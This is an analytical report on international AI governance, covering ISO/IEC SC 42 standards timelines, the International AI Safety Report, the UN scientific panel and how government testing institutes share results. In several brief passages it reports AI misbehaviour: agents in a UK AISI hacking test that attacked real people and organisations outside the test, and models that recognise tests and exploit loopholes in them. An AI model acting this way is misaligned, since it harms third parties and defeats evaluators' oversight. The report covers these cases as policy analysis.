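The table follows the rules of ISO/IEC (2026), which took effect on 5 October 2026.

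| Stage | What happens | What the text needs to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote, normally for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members voting, at least five of which must name experts |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment for at least eight weeks on each draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
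| Enquiry | National bodies vote for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text for six weeks | The same as at enquiry |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | Nothing further |

If all 49 participating members voted and no one else did, a text would pass with 12 votes against it and fail with 13. So neither the American nor the Chinese standards body can block a standard alone. At the committee stage, the chair must try to resolve any sustained opposition but may record it and carry on. A lone objector can still delay a standard, because the committee has to answer every comment and each new committee draft takes at least another eight weeks.

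The formal comment and voting periods are short by comparison. Once members have accepted a proposal, these periods total 26 weeks for a text that passes every stage at the first attempt. The rest of the time goes to writing, answering comments and office work.

An older ISO planning guide offered two-year and three-year tracks, counted from when members approved the proposal. The new rules give every project a single limit of 36 months to reach the approval stage, and a full standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. ISO (2026) warned its committees in May that projects that miss the deadline are automatically cancelled.

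SC 42 may struggle to finish its projects in time. In the year covered by its business plan, it published eight documents and started 17 projects, which left 61 active. At eight a year, finishing them would take more than seven years. Output may well rise as the newer projects mature, but if it doesn't, many will run out of time.

*Updated ISO/IEC Directives* (2026), a commentary by a long-standing member of the sister committee on information security, predicts that the limit will produce less polished standards. It also points out that a national body could defeat a standard it dislikes by drawing the experts into side issues until time runs out. Missing a limit date could also lead to cancellation under the old tracks, but the new rules leave less room to recover.

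### How long the documents took

| Document | Subject | First known date | Published | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risks | Project approved, 6 June 2019 | 6 February 2023 | 44 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI in an organisation | Project approved, about August 2020 (estimate) | 18 December 2023 | About 40 months |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on assessing an AI system's impact | Final text received, 18 October 2024 | May 2025 | About 7 months, for the last steps alone |
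| ISO/IEC 42003 | Guidance on applying 42001 | Project registered, 11 March 2025 | Not by June 2026 | At least 15 months |
| ISO/IEC 42119-5 | Testing machine-learning systems that don't keep learning in use | On the road map, September 2025 | Planned within about 36 months | Not yet known |

The start date for 42001 is an estimate. ISO/IEC (2023) gives its due date as 26 August 2023. If the project was on the three-year track, it began in late August 2020 and finished 114 days late.

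ISO/IEC 23894 took 44 months. Longterm Wiki's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a stored copy of ISO's own page, dates the first committee draft to 1 June 2020, almost exactly a year after the project began. Comments, votes and rewriting took the remaining 32 months. Part of that time fell during the pandemic, when SC 42 held six plenary meetings in a row online, so the process may have taken longer than usual.

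ISO/IEC published 42005 seven months after the final text, although members vote on a final text for only a few weeks. Guidance on applying 42001 would help companies now, but in June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed the project to write it at the opening stage.

Durations are available for only three documents, including the European standard, and all three concern management. They took 38 to 44 months, even though only the European drafters had a legal deadline. This is consistent with the idea that the consensus procedure determined how long the work took and the deadline had little effect.

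### What one clause settles

Clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 cover assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society, according to a summary by Aona AI, a software vendor. A bank that screens loan applications with AI and wants to meet the standard must therefore have a procedure for these assessments and carry it out. The bank still decides, by design, how to measure unfair rejections and how many are too many. ISO/IEC (2023) describe 42001 as a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

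ISO/IEC 23894 is less demanding, since it is guidance that any organisation can adapt to its own circumstances. ISO/IEC 5259-2, from November 2024, comes closer to measurement because it defines measures of data quality. One such measure would be the share of records with nothing missing. Two laboratories could get the same figure for a dataset, but they couldn't tell from it how a model trained on that data behaves.

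A test standard for AI models would have to specify every setting that the Network's cybersecurity teams had to agree on, such as the number of attempts and the token limit. A laboratory in Nairobi could then repeat a test from Seoul without contacting anyone.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 plans to cover testing in the 42119 series, which it is writing with JTC 1's software engineering committee. It expected to have an ontology, a formal map of testing terms, within 12 months of September 2025. Its road map allows about 36 months for the introduction to the series and for the part on machine-learning systems that don't keep learning in use. It puts coverage of systems that do keep learning more than five years out.

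In April 2026 Singapore proposed another part on benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI. Singapore did much of the testing in the Network's joint exercises, so this proposal is probably the best way for the Network's lessons to reach a worldwide standard. If members accepted it in 2026, it would have until 2029 to reach the approval stage, or 2030 with an extension.

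Another proposal faltered at the start. Voting on the *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* closed on 9 December 2025, according to ISO/IEC. Seven weeks later, it was back at the preliminary stage, which comes before a formal proposal. Members had most likely declined to start the project. Its scope may have been a reason, because it combined testing with ethics, security and the needs of several industries, but excluded proprietary models, which include most of the leading ones.

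For test standards, ISO and IEC do not count time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try out the same method, towards the 36 months. Singapore and Korea's second round of agent tests was close to such a trial. A committee could run a similar exercise to check whether different laboratories get matching scores from its draft clause, and fix the clause before the vote if they don't.

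### Is a process standard worth having?

The case for process standards is that a committee this broad can agree on them. A hospital and a bank can both accept a duty to assess their AI systems without agreeing on what counts as a serious harm. The same goes for countries with different laws. Process standards also go out of date more slowly than benchmarks. A benchmark that took 44 months to standardise might be useless by the time it came out, as GSM8K would have been.

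One objection to process standards is that a company can have an excellent procedure and a dangerous product. Defenders reply that certification helps hold companies to their procedures, because an outside auditor checks whether the company does what it has written down, and customers who can't inspect the company themselves can ask for the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for these auditors and, according to ISO/IEC, is meant to make certificates comparable and reproducible.

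Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the text unchanged as an Indian standard, and Slovenia published the European version in May 2026 (SIST, 2026). Companies that follow the European version are not thereby presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. The AI law Colorado passed in 2024 named 42001 among the frameworks a company could follow as part of a legal defence, but in 2025 the state postponed the date the law would take effect.

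Uptake of 42001 has been good, and certification addresses the criticism that nobody checks the paperwork. But certification doesn't help much with comparing products, because the certificates that 42006 makes comparable cover management. Auditors worked without these AI-specific rules for about 19 months, until 42006 came out in July 2025. Anthropic received its certificate during that period. One of its models later carried out attacks during testing, but this doesn't prove that the auditors made a mistake, because a management system certificate doesn't assess how a model will behave.

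### Do commercial interests slow committees down?

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied delay using records from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets standards for exchanging data over the internet and also works by consensus. Between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial, IETF standards took longer and longer to finish.

In Simcoe's model of the bargaining, each participant wants a good standard but also wants it to favour their own technology, so participants hold out longer when more money depends on the choice. To test this, he measured how far private companies dominated each working group, and compared IETF documents meant to become standards with IETF documents that carried less weight. If the technology had become more complicated, or the organisation overloaded, both kinds should have slowed down. He found that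 greater commercial involvement went with extra delay for the standards in particular, and linked the slowdown to conflict over who would gain.

The comparison group makes this better evidence than a participant's account of why a deadline slipped. But the finding may not fully apply to SC 42. Internet companies often had rival technologies, and only one could become the standard, whereas a clause on impact assessments doesn't make anyone's product obsolete. The share of company participants is also an indirect measure of conflict, because a group with many company experts may be working on a harder problem. The comparison only partly rules that out.

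Simcoe's result suggests that guidance should move faster than requirements, because less depends on it. But in SC 42, 23894, which is guidance, took about four months longer than 42001, which sets requirements. Two documents are too few to count against the theory, especially with a pandemic in between. Test standards should provide a better check. A benchmark that ranks companies' models creates winners and losers, which a management procedure does not, so if Simcoe is right, the 42119 parts on testing methods should take longer than the introduction to the series.

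### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST, the American standards agency, began a pilot project to speed up the early stages. It writes a "zero draft", which is as complete as NIST can make it, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. According to NIST, people in the field kept saying that AI standards should come quickly and should also draw on many kinds of expertise that standards committees usually lack, two needs that are hard to meet together. NIST therefore collects comments from anyone before the formal process starts.

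NIST initially offered four topics and took up two, according to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. One is public documentation of datasets and models. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) set out a plan for it in September 2025, and *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first full draft, followed in July 2026. NIST took comments until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), and called the next revision "possibly final". The other topic is testing. NIST published an outline in July 2025 and still had only an outline a year later. At the end of July 2026, NIST had yet to submit either draft standard to a standards body.

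The pilot thus took 16 months to produce its first full draft. SC 42 had a committee draft of 23894 after 12 months, so a zero draft that replaced that stage entirely would have saved about a quarter of the 44 months but taken longer than that to prepare. ISO's count would have left out the preparation, because it starts only when members approve a project. A zero draft could still save time overall if the early comments settled disputes that would otherwise come up at the committee stage. That stage and the later votes took 32 months for 23894. Simcoe's findings give some reason to doubt that the disputes would be settled early. Companies with money at stake have little reason to give way in an American consultation when they can argue again in SC 42, and NIST expects its texts to change there.

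Even a standard finished quickly would not give testers a common method. The zero draft on testing is meant to offer a general framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements and objectives, and NIST has decided not to focus the draft on specific methods. NIST took a similar approach in a separate August 2026 draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a structured way for organisations to build their own evaluations. Each organisation may end up with a better test for its own purposes, but two organisations will have no reason to expect the same score.

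## Do international scientific reports on AI keep to their timetables?

The International AI Safety Report and a new UN scientific panel have both mostly kept to their dates. The first full Safety Report came out less than 15 months after governments asked for it, and the UN panel published its first report 120 days after it first met. By comparison, the standards committee SC 42 took more than three years over each of its two main management documents. It helped the scientific panels that no government had to approve their text, and that they could publish a preliminary version when the full one wasn't ready. There is much less evidence that anyone has based a decision on their reports.

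### The International AI Safety Report

On 2 November 2023, the 29 countries and the EU represented at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the report to a summary of existing research, to be published before the next AI Safety Summit. Yoshua Bengio would chair the work, supported by a British secretariat.

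Three months later, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedures and scheduled two versions, one for the second quarter of 2024 and one for the fourth. It made the secretariat responsible for delivering on time, collecting the advisory panel's comments and coordinating the edits that followed.

| Publication | Date promised | Date published | Result |
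|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | Second quarter of 2024, before the next summit | May 2024, the week before the Seoul summit | On time |
| First full report | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 29 days late |
| Second full report | Early 2026, before the summit in India | 3 February 2026 | On time |
| UN panel's first report | In time for the Geneva dialogue of 6–7 July 2026 | 1 July 2026 | On time, but labelled preliminary |

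This record looks slightly better than it is. At Bletchley, governments expected one report before the next summit, but by then they had only an interim version. The full report followed eight months later. The delay did little harm, because the UK government (2025) still published the full report 12 days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. The date for the second edition is a weak test, because the promise in Kyodo News PR Wire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* came only about ten weeks before publication, when much of the text probably existed already.

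Between the two full editions, the team published two shorter "Key Updates". The 2024 procedures had not provided for these, so they had no original deadline to meet. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), came out in October 2025 and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. It explained that AI was changing too quickly for a yearly publication. The second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, with Bengio and 68 others as authors. No further update appears to have come out between February and early December 2026, although the pace of change is as strong a reason for them as ever. In February, Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. Five months later, the UN panel put the figure for conversational AI at over a billion. The two may not have counted quite the same thing,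 but a minister relying on the older figure would have been well out of date.

About 75 experts contributed to the interim report. Wikipedia's article on the series counts 96 for the first full report, and PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) gives over 100 for the second. Most of them advised or reviewed. The second full report names 33 writers besides Bengio, from universities, research institutes and non-profits. Outside reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so these companies could comment on an assessment of their own products. The writers decided which comments to accept.

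Press releases describe the report as backed by some 30 countries, which means that each country nominated somebody to the advisory panel. The interim report had nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and the OECD joined later. Many nominees are officials rather than researchers. In July 2025, the UK government listed a lawyer from the Department of Commerce as the American nominee, while Australia and the Philippines had yet to name anyone. By February 2026, both had named someone and the United States was no longer listed, leaving 29 countries. According to the disclaimer in the second edition, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

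The second edition also covers less than the first. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to focus on risks that arise with the most advanced models. They also wanted to avoid repeating the work of the new UN panel, which had a much wider task.

### The UN panel

The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, without a vote against. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call that autumn drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, considering both their expertise and the balance of disciplines, regions and sexes. No country could have more than two members. Members serve three-year terms and, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*,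 receive no pay.

The August agreement did not hold in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes an American diplomat who called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. Two Americans still sit on it, because members serve in a personal capacity.

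Money was a problem from the start. The Assembly had asked for support "within existing resources", but at the press conference where Guterres announced his list, a South African journalist pointed out that the UN was talking about running out of money in July. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to fund a purpose of global interest (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). Existing resources were not enough, but Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, contributed money or help in kind. The secretariat acknowledges in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that the panel could not have done its work without them.

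The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Its members then held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Three staff from the United Nations University helped edit and draft the report, and answered to the panel rather than the UN on its content. The report came out on 1 July, five days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

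The panel delivered what it had promised if its "preliminary" report counts as the "inaugural annual report" that the UN had announced for Geneva. The panel had yet to consult outside experts more widely when it published the text in July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page calls the text due for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, the "next annual report", which implies that the July text counts as the first. That is a fair reading, since the July text covers all seven of the areas the panel chose, from science to child safety. But the panel met a very tight deadline partly by accepting a less complete report, much as the British government had done with its interim report in 2024.

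The report shows some signs of haste. At the launch, the summary was available in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. Two of the bibliography's 386 entries are for the same edition of the International AI Safety Report. Readers also can't trace every claim to good evidence, so the report only partly meets the applicability criterion. For example, the panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, but cites one paper from 2015, which can't show how far such methods had come by 2026. The claim is very likely true, but an official who had to defend it in a negotiation would need a better source.

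Most of the documented responses to the report come from the UN and its agencies. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the Geneva meeting discussed the findings in four thematic groups. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) repeats the co-chairs' warnings without assessing them. The report therefore reached the meeting it was written for, but the organisers had always planned that, so its discussion there is weak evidence that any government learned from it.

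### Who has the last word on the text?

Suppose a draft states that tests can't rule out that a certain model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and one government wants the sentence removed. Under the 2024 procedures for the International AI Safety Report, that government's nominee could object in the advisory panel, which was to meet at least twice for each report. Bengio and the secretariat would look for wording that everyone accepted, and if they failed, Bengio would decide. If he kept the sentence, the nominee would see a near-final version and could ask only for a note of dissent in a footnote or an appendix.

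When the British government published these rules, it said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had helped inspire them, but it did not copy the IPCC's best-known procedure, line-by-line government approval. Scientists write the IPCC's long assessments, and governments accept these as a whole, but government delegates must agree by consensus on every line of the short summary for policymakers. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, so delegates can't invent findings, though they can insist on making a sentence vaguer or removing it.

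In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a middle option for the UN. An advisory council could amend the panel's wording by a two-thirds majority and would approve the final text by consensus if possible, or by two-thirds if not. The UN instead left the text to the panel.

| Text | Who settles the wording | What an objector can do |
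|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and the writers | Comment on drafts; under the 2024 rules, have a dissent printed |
| UN panel's report | The 40 members, by broad consensus | A member can disagree on single points; governments have no formal say |
| Oxford's proposal for the UN | An advisory council | Persuade two-thirds of the council to change the text |
| IPCC summary for policymakers | Government delegates, by consensus, with the scientists present | Withhold agreement |

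Both AI reports probably appeared on time partly because their authors, rather than governments, controlled the text. The United States had a nominee on the advisory panel in July 2025 but none by February 2026, and it voted against the UN panel's membership. Its opposition did not affect either publication date, but it could have delayed either report if governments had needed to agree on the text by consensus.

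An IPCC approval session usually lasts a week or two, while a full assessment takes several years, mostly for writing and review. Adding such a session would therefore not make an AI panel as slow as the IPCC. The greater danger is that the session might end without agreement just before a summit, when these reports are due.

A government that has approved a text line by line can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of some academics, whereas any government can ignore the International AI Safety Report without consequence. Oxford's proposal was meant to win this kind of political commitment without giving any single state a veto, and the 117 to 2 vote suggests that a two-thirds rule could have worked despite American opposition. But the rule would also let two-thirds of the council rewrite a finding they disliked, such as one about governments using AI for surveillance, regardless of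 the authors' evidence.

### What are the reports good for?

The UN panel is the best-documented user of the International AI Safety Report. It cites the 2026 edition on what is driving progress in AI, the weakness of existing governance and the misuse of open-weight models. This only just counts as uptake by an outside body, because Bengio leads both groups and three of the UN panel's members have had roles in the International AI Safety Report. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers on the 2026 edition, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to its advisory panel in 2025. Governments therefore shouldn't treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation. For example, both describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who wait for proof of a risk may act too late.

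Governments have publicized the reports. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents its findings to the public. This publicity doesn't show that a legislature, standards committee or regulator decided anything because of a finding in either report. The reports may well have had undocumented influence, since an official can use one to brief a minister without citing it. They also avoid recommendations, so legislators looking for rules to copy will find more in the EU's code of practice.

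These reports are probably most useful in countries that can't test models themselves. The United Nations report notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced systems. A ministry in such a country can learn from Bengio and colleagues that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. It can also learn that models now more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it, so it has good reason to ask a supplier how it checked for this. The ministry still can't learn from either report whether the product it wants to buy is safe.

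The UN panel describes SC 42, the Network and several similar forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and calls a platform based at the UN a promising option. The description is fair in that none of these bodies covers the whole subject or includes every country. But the recommendation fits poorly with the panel's mandate to avoid prescribing policy, and the UN created the panel.

The record suggests that these panels had an easier job than bodies that have to agree on a test. They only had to summarise existing research, and where it conflicts they could report the conflict, which a standards committee can't do. The UN panel writes, for instance, that researchers can't yet say with confidence whether AI's gains on single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy, which is a complete and useful finding. So punctual reports are poor evidence that a chair with the final say, or a summit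 as a deadline, would get a testing standard finished on time. The appointed drafters of the EU code also finished quickly, but they too could leave the hardest measurements to others.

Supporters of the panels can reply that shared findings have to come first. As Guterres said at the launch in July, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." This argument is convincing for thresholds. Two governments are unlikely to agree on what virology test score should stop a model's release if they disagree about whether a lack of such knowledge is what prevents people from making weapons.

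The argument for waiting for shared findings is much less convincing for methods of measurement. In November 2024, two months before the first full International AI Safety Report, the American, British and Singaporean institutes found out why their tests of school mathematics gave different scores, and they didn't need a common view of any risk to do it. Findings also depend on tests at least as much as the reverse. The UN panel calls evaluation methods underdeveloped, and Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder. A report that summarises unreliable tests is no more reliable than the tests, even if many experts sign it. And if evidence already tends to arrive too late, putting off work on testing until governments have shared findings would delay it further.

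The panels could shorten that wait by specifying which measurements would settle the questions they leave open. The governments at Bletchley asked for something similar when they said the first report should include research priorities. The UN panel lists gaps in the evidence but doesn't specify the measurements that would fill them. On biological weapons, it notes that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs and that the extent of the risk is poorly understood, but it doesn't name a study that would reduce the uncertainty. Human uplift studies, the subject of the American institute's November 2026 draft, would be an obvious choice.

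## What do government testers share with one another, and what do they hold back?

Government institutes freely share most of their methods and software, but they publish results with gaps, keep many test questions secret and rarely work with a foreign partner on an unreleased model. This limits what a scientific panel can summarise and what other testers can check. Britain and the United States jointly tested unreleased models twice in late 2024, but their cooperation still depended on Washington's permission. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. It reportedly dropped the request in October.

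### From methods to models

The table runs roughly from the easiest thing to share to the hardest.

| What an institute could share | What stands in the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Little, apart from the time it takes to write them down | The Network's guidance of July 2026 |
| Code and logs | Logs may contain dangerous answers or a developer's confidential material | Britain's free testing software |
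| Test questions | Dangerous content; leakage into training data | Britain's private hacking tasks |
| Results | Contracts with developers; findings that would help an attacker | The US–UK reports of 2024 |
| Access to unreleased models | The developer's consent, secrecy law, competition between companies and states | The tests behind those reports |
| Reports of serious incidents | Embarrassment, legal liability, unfinished investigations | Britain's report on its own testing in 2026 |

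Testing software has spread without any agreement between governments. In spring 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, its program for running tests, as open source, which it described as a way to coordinate across borders. Later that year the American institute adapted a public benchmark to run on Inspect. Although the two institutes were close partners, Inspect's uptake is clearer than that of the Network's guidance.

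Test questions are harder to share because published ones can end up in training data, so the British institute writes many of its own and keeps them private. Even private questions reach the developer when a tester runs a closed model on the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the tester can't easily check that it kept none.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The tests depended on two sets of agreements. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to share access to models and transfer staff, according to UK AISI, but the only joint test they promised was on a publicly accessible model. The institutes also had agreements with leading AI companies, and British access to models before release was voluntary for the companies.

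The first test covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then called, ran separate tests of its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and of how well its safeguards resisted misuse. Staff first tried the model on practice tasks, checked the results for faults that might be holding it back, and adjusted the prompts and test environments before the full run.

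For biology, the American team used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research. Without outside tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category tested except reading tables. With tools, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British team withheld its biology findings and gave no reason, though the obvious explanation is hazardous content. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the two institutes agreed on the most sensitive subject they tested.

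The second test covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version that lacked some of the final safeguards and had trouble using tools, which the teams partly fixed by changing the software around it. They did not test safeguards this time but kept the other three subjects. Experts from the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency also read records of the hacking tests.

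The two institutes' hacking results support different conclusions. Both institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public tasks | 45% | 35% |
| UK: tasks for a "technical non-expert" | 79% | 90% |
| UK: tasks for a "cybersecurity apprentice" | 46% | 46% |

The American result suggests that o1 was ahead of earlier models, but the British results do not. In the American test, o1 led by only four tasks, and each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the choice of tasks could easily explain the lead. The institutes also used different tasks and different software around the model. Of the 47 British tasks, 32 were private, so an outside team can't rerun the whole British test to find out why the results differ. The pilot on Llama-3.1 involved a less sensitive model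 but was a better check on the testers, because its three teams ran the same questions and exchanged their logs.

Both developers received initial findings before release. The public report on Claude came out 28 days after release and the one on o1 13 days after, according to the dates in UK AISI's list of publications. No public evidence shows that either test delayed or changed a release, and both reports warn readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe or ready for release. The developers may have acted on the findings privately. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test among the company's work with outside experts, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic used the findings, because a company can cite a test without learning anything from it.

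Still, less than nine months after the agreement, the two institutes had delivered more than their governments promised. An outside team can repeat much of the American half of the testing because it relied on public benchmarks.

### Why two institutes could do what ten did not

In the pilot that autumn, Singapore worked with the same two institutes on a model that was already public, and according to NIST, their experts met weekly. The pilot went well enough that lack of skill is unlikely to be the main reason Singapore took no part in the tests of Claude and o1.

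The need for permission better explains what testers hold back. If every institute needs its own contract with every developer, two institutes and two developers need four contracts, plus one agreement between the governments. Ten institutes would need 20 contracts with the same two developers, plus 45 agreements between pairs of governments. A single agreement for the whole Network could replace those 45, but it would have to satisfy the member with the strictest secrecy law, and developers would have to trust the member with the weakest security.

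Developers may also be wary of particular members. The EU AI Office, for example, can now fine the companies whose models it would test, and other members have AI companies of their own. Access before release is also short. Two teams already described the period as limited, and ten would have to share it.

Contracts matter less when the model comes from a rival country and is already public. In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their findings a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents one set of results under both names (the American institute was called CAISI that summer). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It scored 32% on a public benchmark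 of 41 hacking tasks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

This was the kind of joint test that the 2024 agreement had promised. The institutes were also unusually open about whose models they tested. Unlike the teams in the Network's later exercises, they named the two Chinese models in their written findings, though they described the American ones only as a group. Joint results therefore seem easiest to publish when the institutes don't need the developer's cooperation.

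### Who tested the strongest models of 2026?

In April 2026 the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. According to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. She offered them lessons and cooperation, but the article doesn't mention access to the model.

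In June the American government blocked Mythos over safety concerns. About two weeks later it let Anthropic supply the model to some trusted American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). But by 25 July the British institute was running Mythos 5 in its own tests, with some of Anthropic's safety filters switched off.

The EU was slower to get the model. On 10 September, The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reported that the European Commission had confirmed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) added that Brussels had been negotiating for access. ENISA is separate from the AI Office.

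By the week the EU's access to Mythos 5 became public, Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1. It offered this model only to a set of American organisations, so neither the EU nor Britain had access. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first Anthropic model whose pre-release tests left out the British institute.

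The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), an administration official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". Reviewing models before the British did had supposedly been American policy for every new frontier model, although the British institute had taken part in earlier pre-release tests. The policy is compatible with those tests if American officials had finished their reviews early enough for the British to test before release.

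On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report but included no immediate comment from the administration or the two companies.

The institutes were the same before and after the request, and nothing in the reports suggests that the 2024 agreement had changed or that the British had become less able to test. So the most likely reason access stopped and then became possible again is a political decision in Washington. Britain had no legal right to access, since companies gave it voluntarily. The EU's AI Office can evaluate models by law, but that power probably doesn't help much with a model that a company offers only to American organisations.

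### What the newer agreements promise

Britain has signed several agreements that could spread what its institute learns. A memorandum from May aims to share information on AI capabilities, risks and testing practice, conduct joint research, and support the Network, according to the Australian Government (2026). In June, Britain and Germany agreed to cooperate on research, testing and standards, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. Other countries have made agreements without Britain. Canada and Australia have a memorandum on AI safety, and France and Germany announced a partnership on 17 July, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026).

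The UK–Canada partnership of 13 October 2026 has the most detailed terms on sharing. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will work on compatible security standards and hold regular exchanges on new capabilities, risks and test methods. They will also share more information, with sensitive reports going through "appropriate Five Eyes channels".

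The Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) already have procedures for sharing secret material, so Britain could still give Canada a finding that is too dangerous to publish. But only four of the Network's ten members belong to this group. France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU would need another channel, and the more findings governments classify, the fewer will reach the whole Network.

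The terms are weaker on joint work, with Britain and Canada only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Progress on exchanges seems slow, since the two countries had already planned staff secondments in their first agreement in May 2024, described in ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. Neither the Canadian terms nor the Australian aims mention access to unreleased models. Britain may not be able to promise it, because the developers decide who uses their models and the American government can pressure them. If Britain loses access, its partners also lose what they hoped to learn from that access.

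### When a test goes wrong

Reports of serious incidents are unusual in that an institute can publish its own without asking a developer's permission or handing over a model. On 28 July 2026 Britain's institute, UK AISI, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It found that AI agents in a hacking test had targeted real people and organisations outside the test. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

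The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem. It then notified GitHub, the software platform involved, and others who were affected. It also planned a review with METR, an independent evaluator. The institute admitted that it had left the internet open to the agents, had no system for monitoring the test live, and had not reconsidered these choices quickly enough as models improved.

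Other testers could use this information immediately, because the institute says open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in such tests. The report doesn't mention an early warning to the other institutes in the Network. The institute may have sent one privately, but a standing rule requiring such warnings would be safer than leaving the decision to staff during an emergency. It would be enough to tell other testers which kind of test to pause and which settings to check, without describing the agents' methods.

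Governments find it harder to share information about incidents at companies. On 9 October a new American task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice report serious incidents to the AI Office. Neither rule, as publicly described, ensures that one government's reports reach another.

### How far should sharing go?

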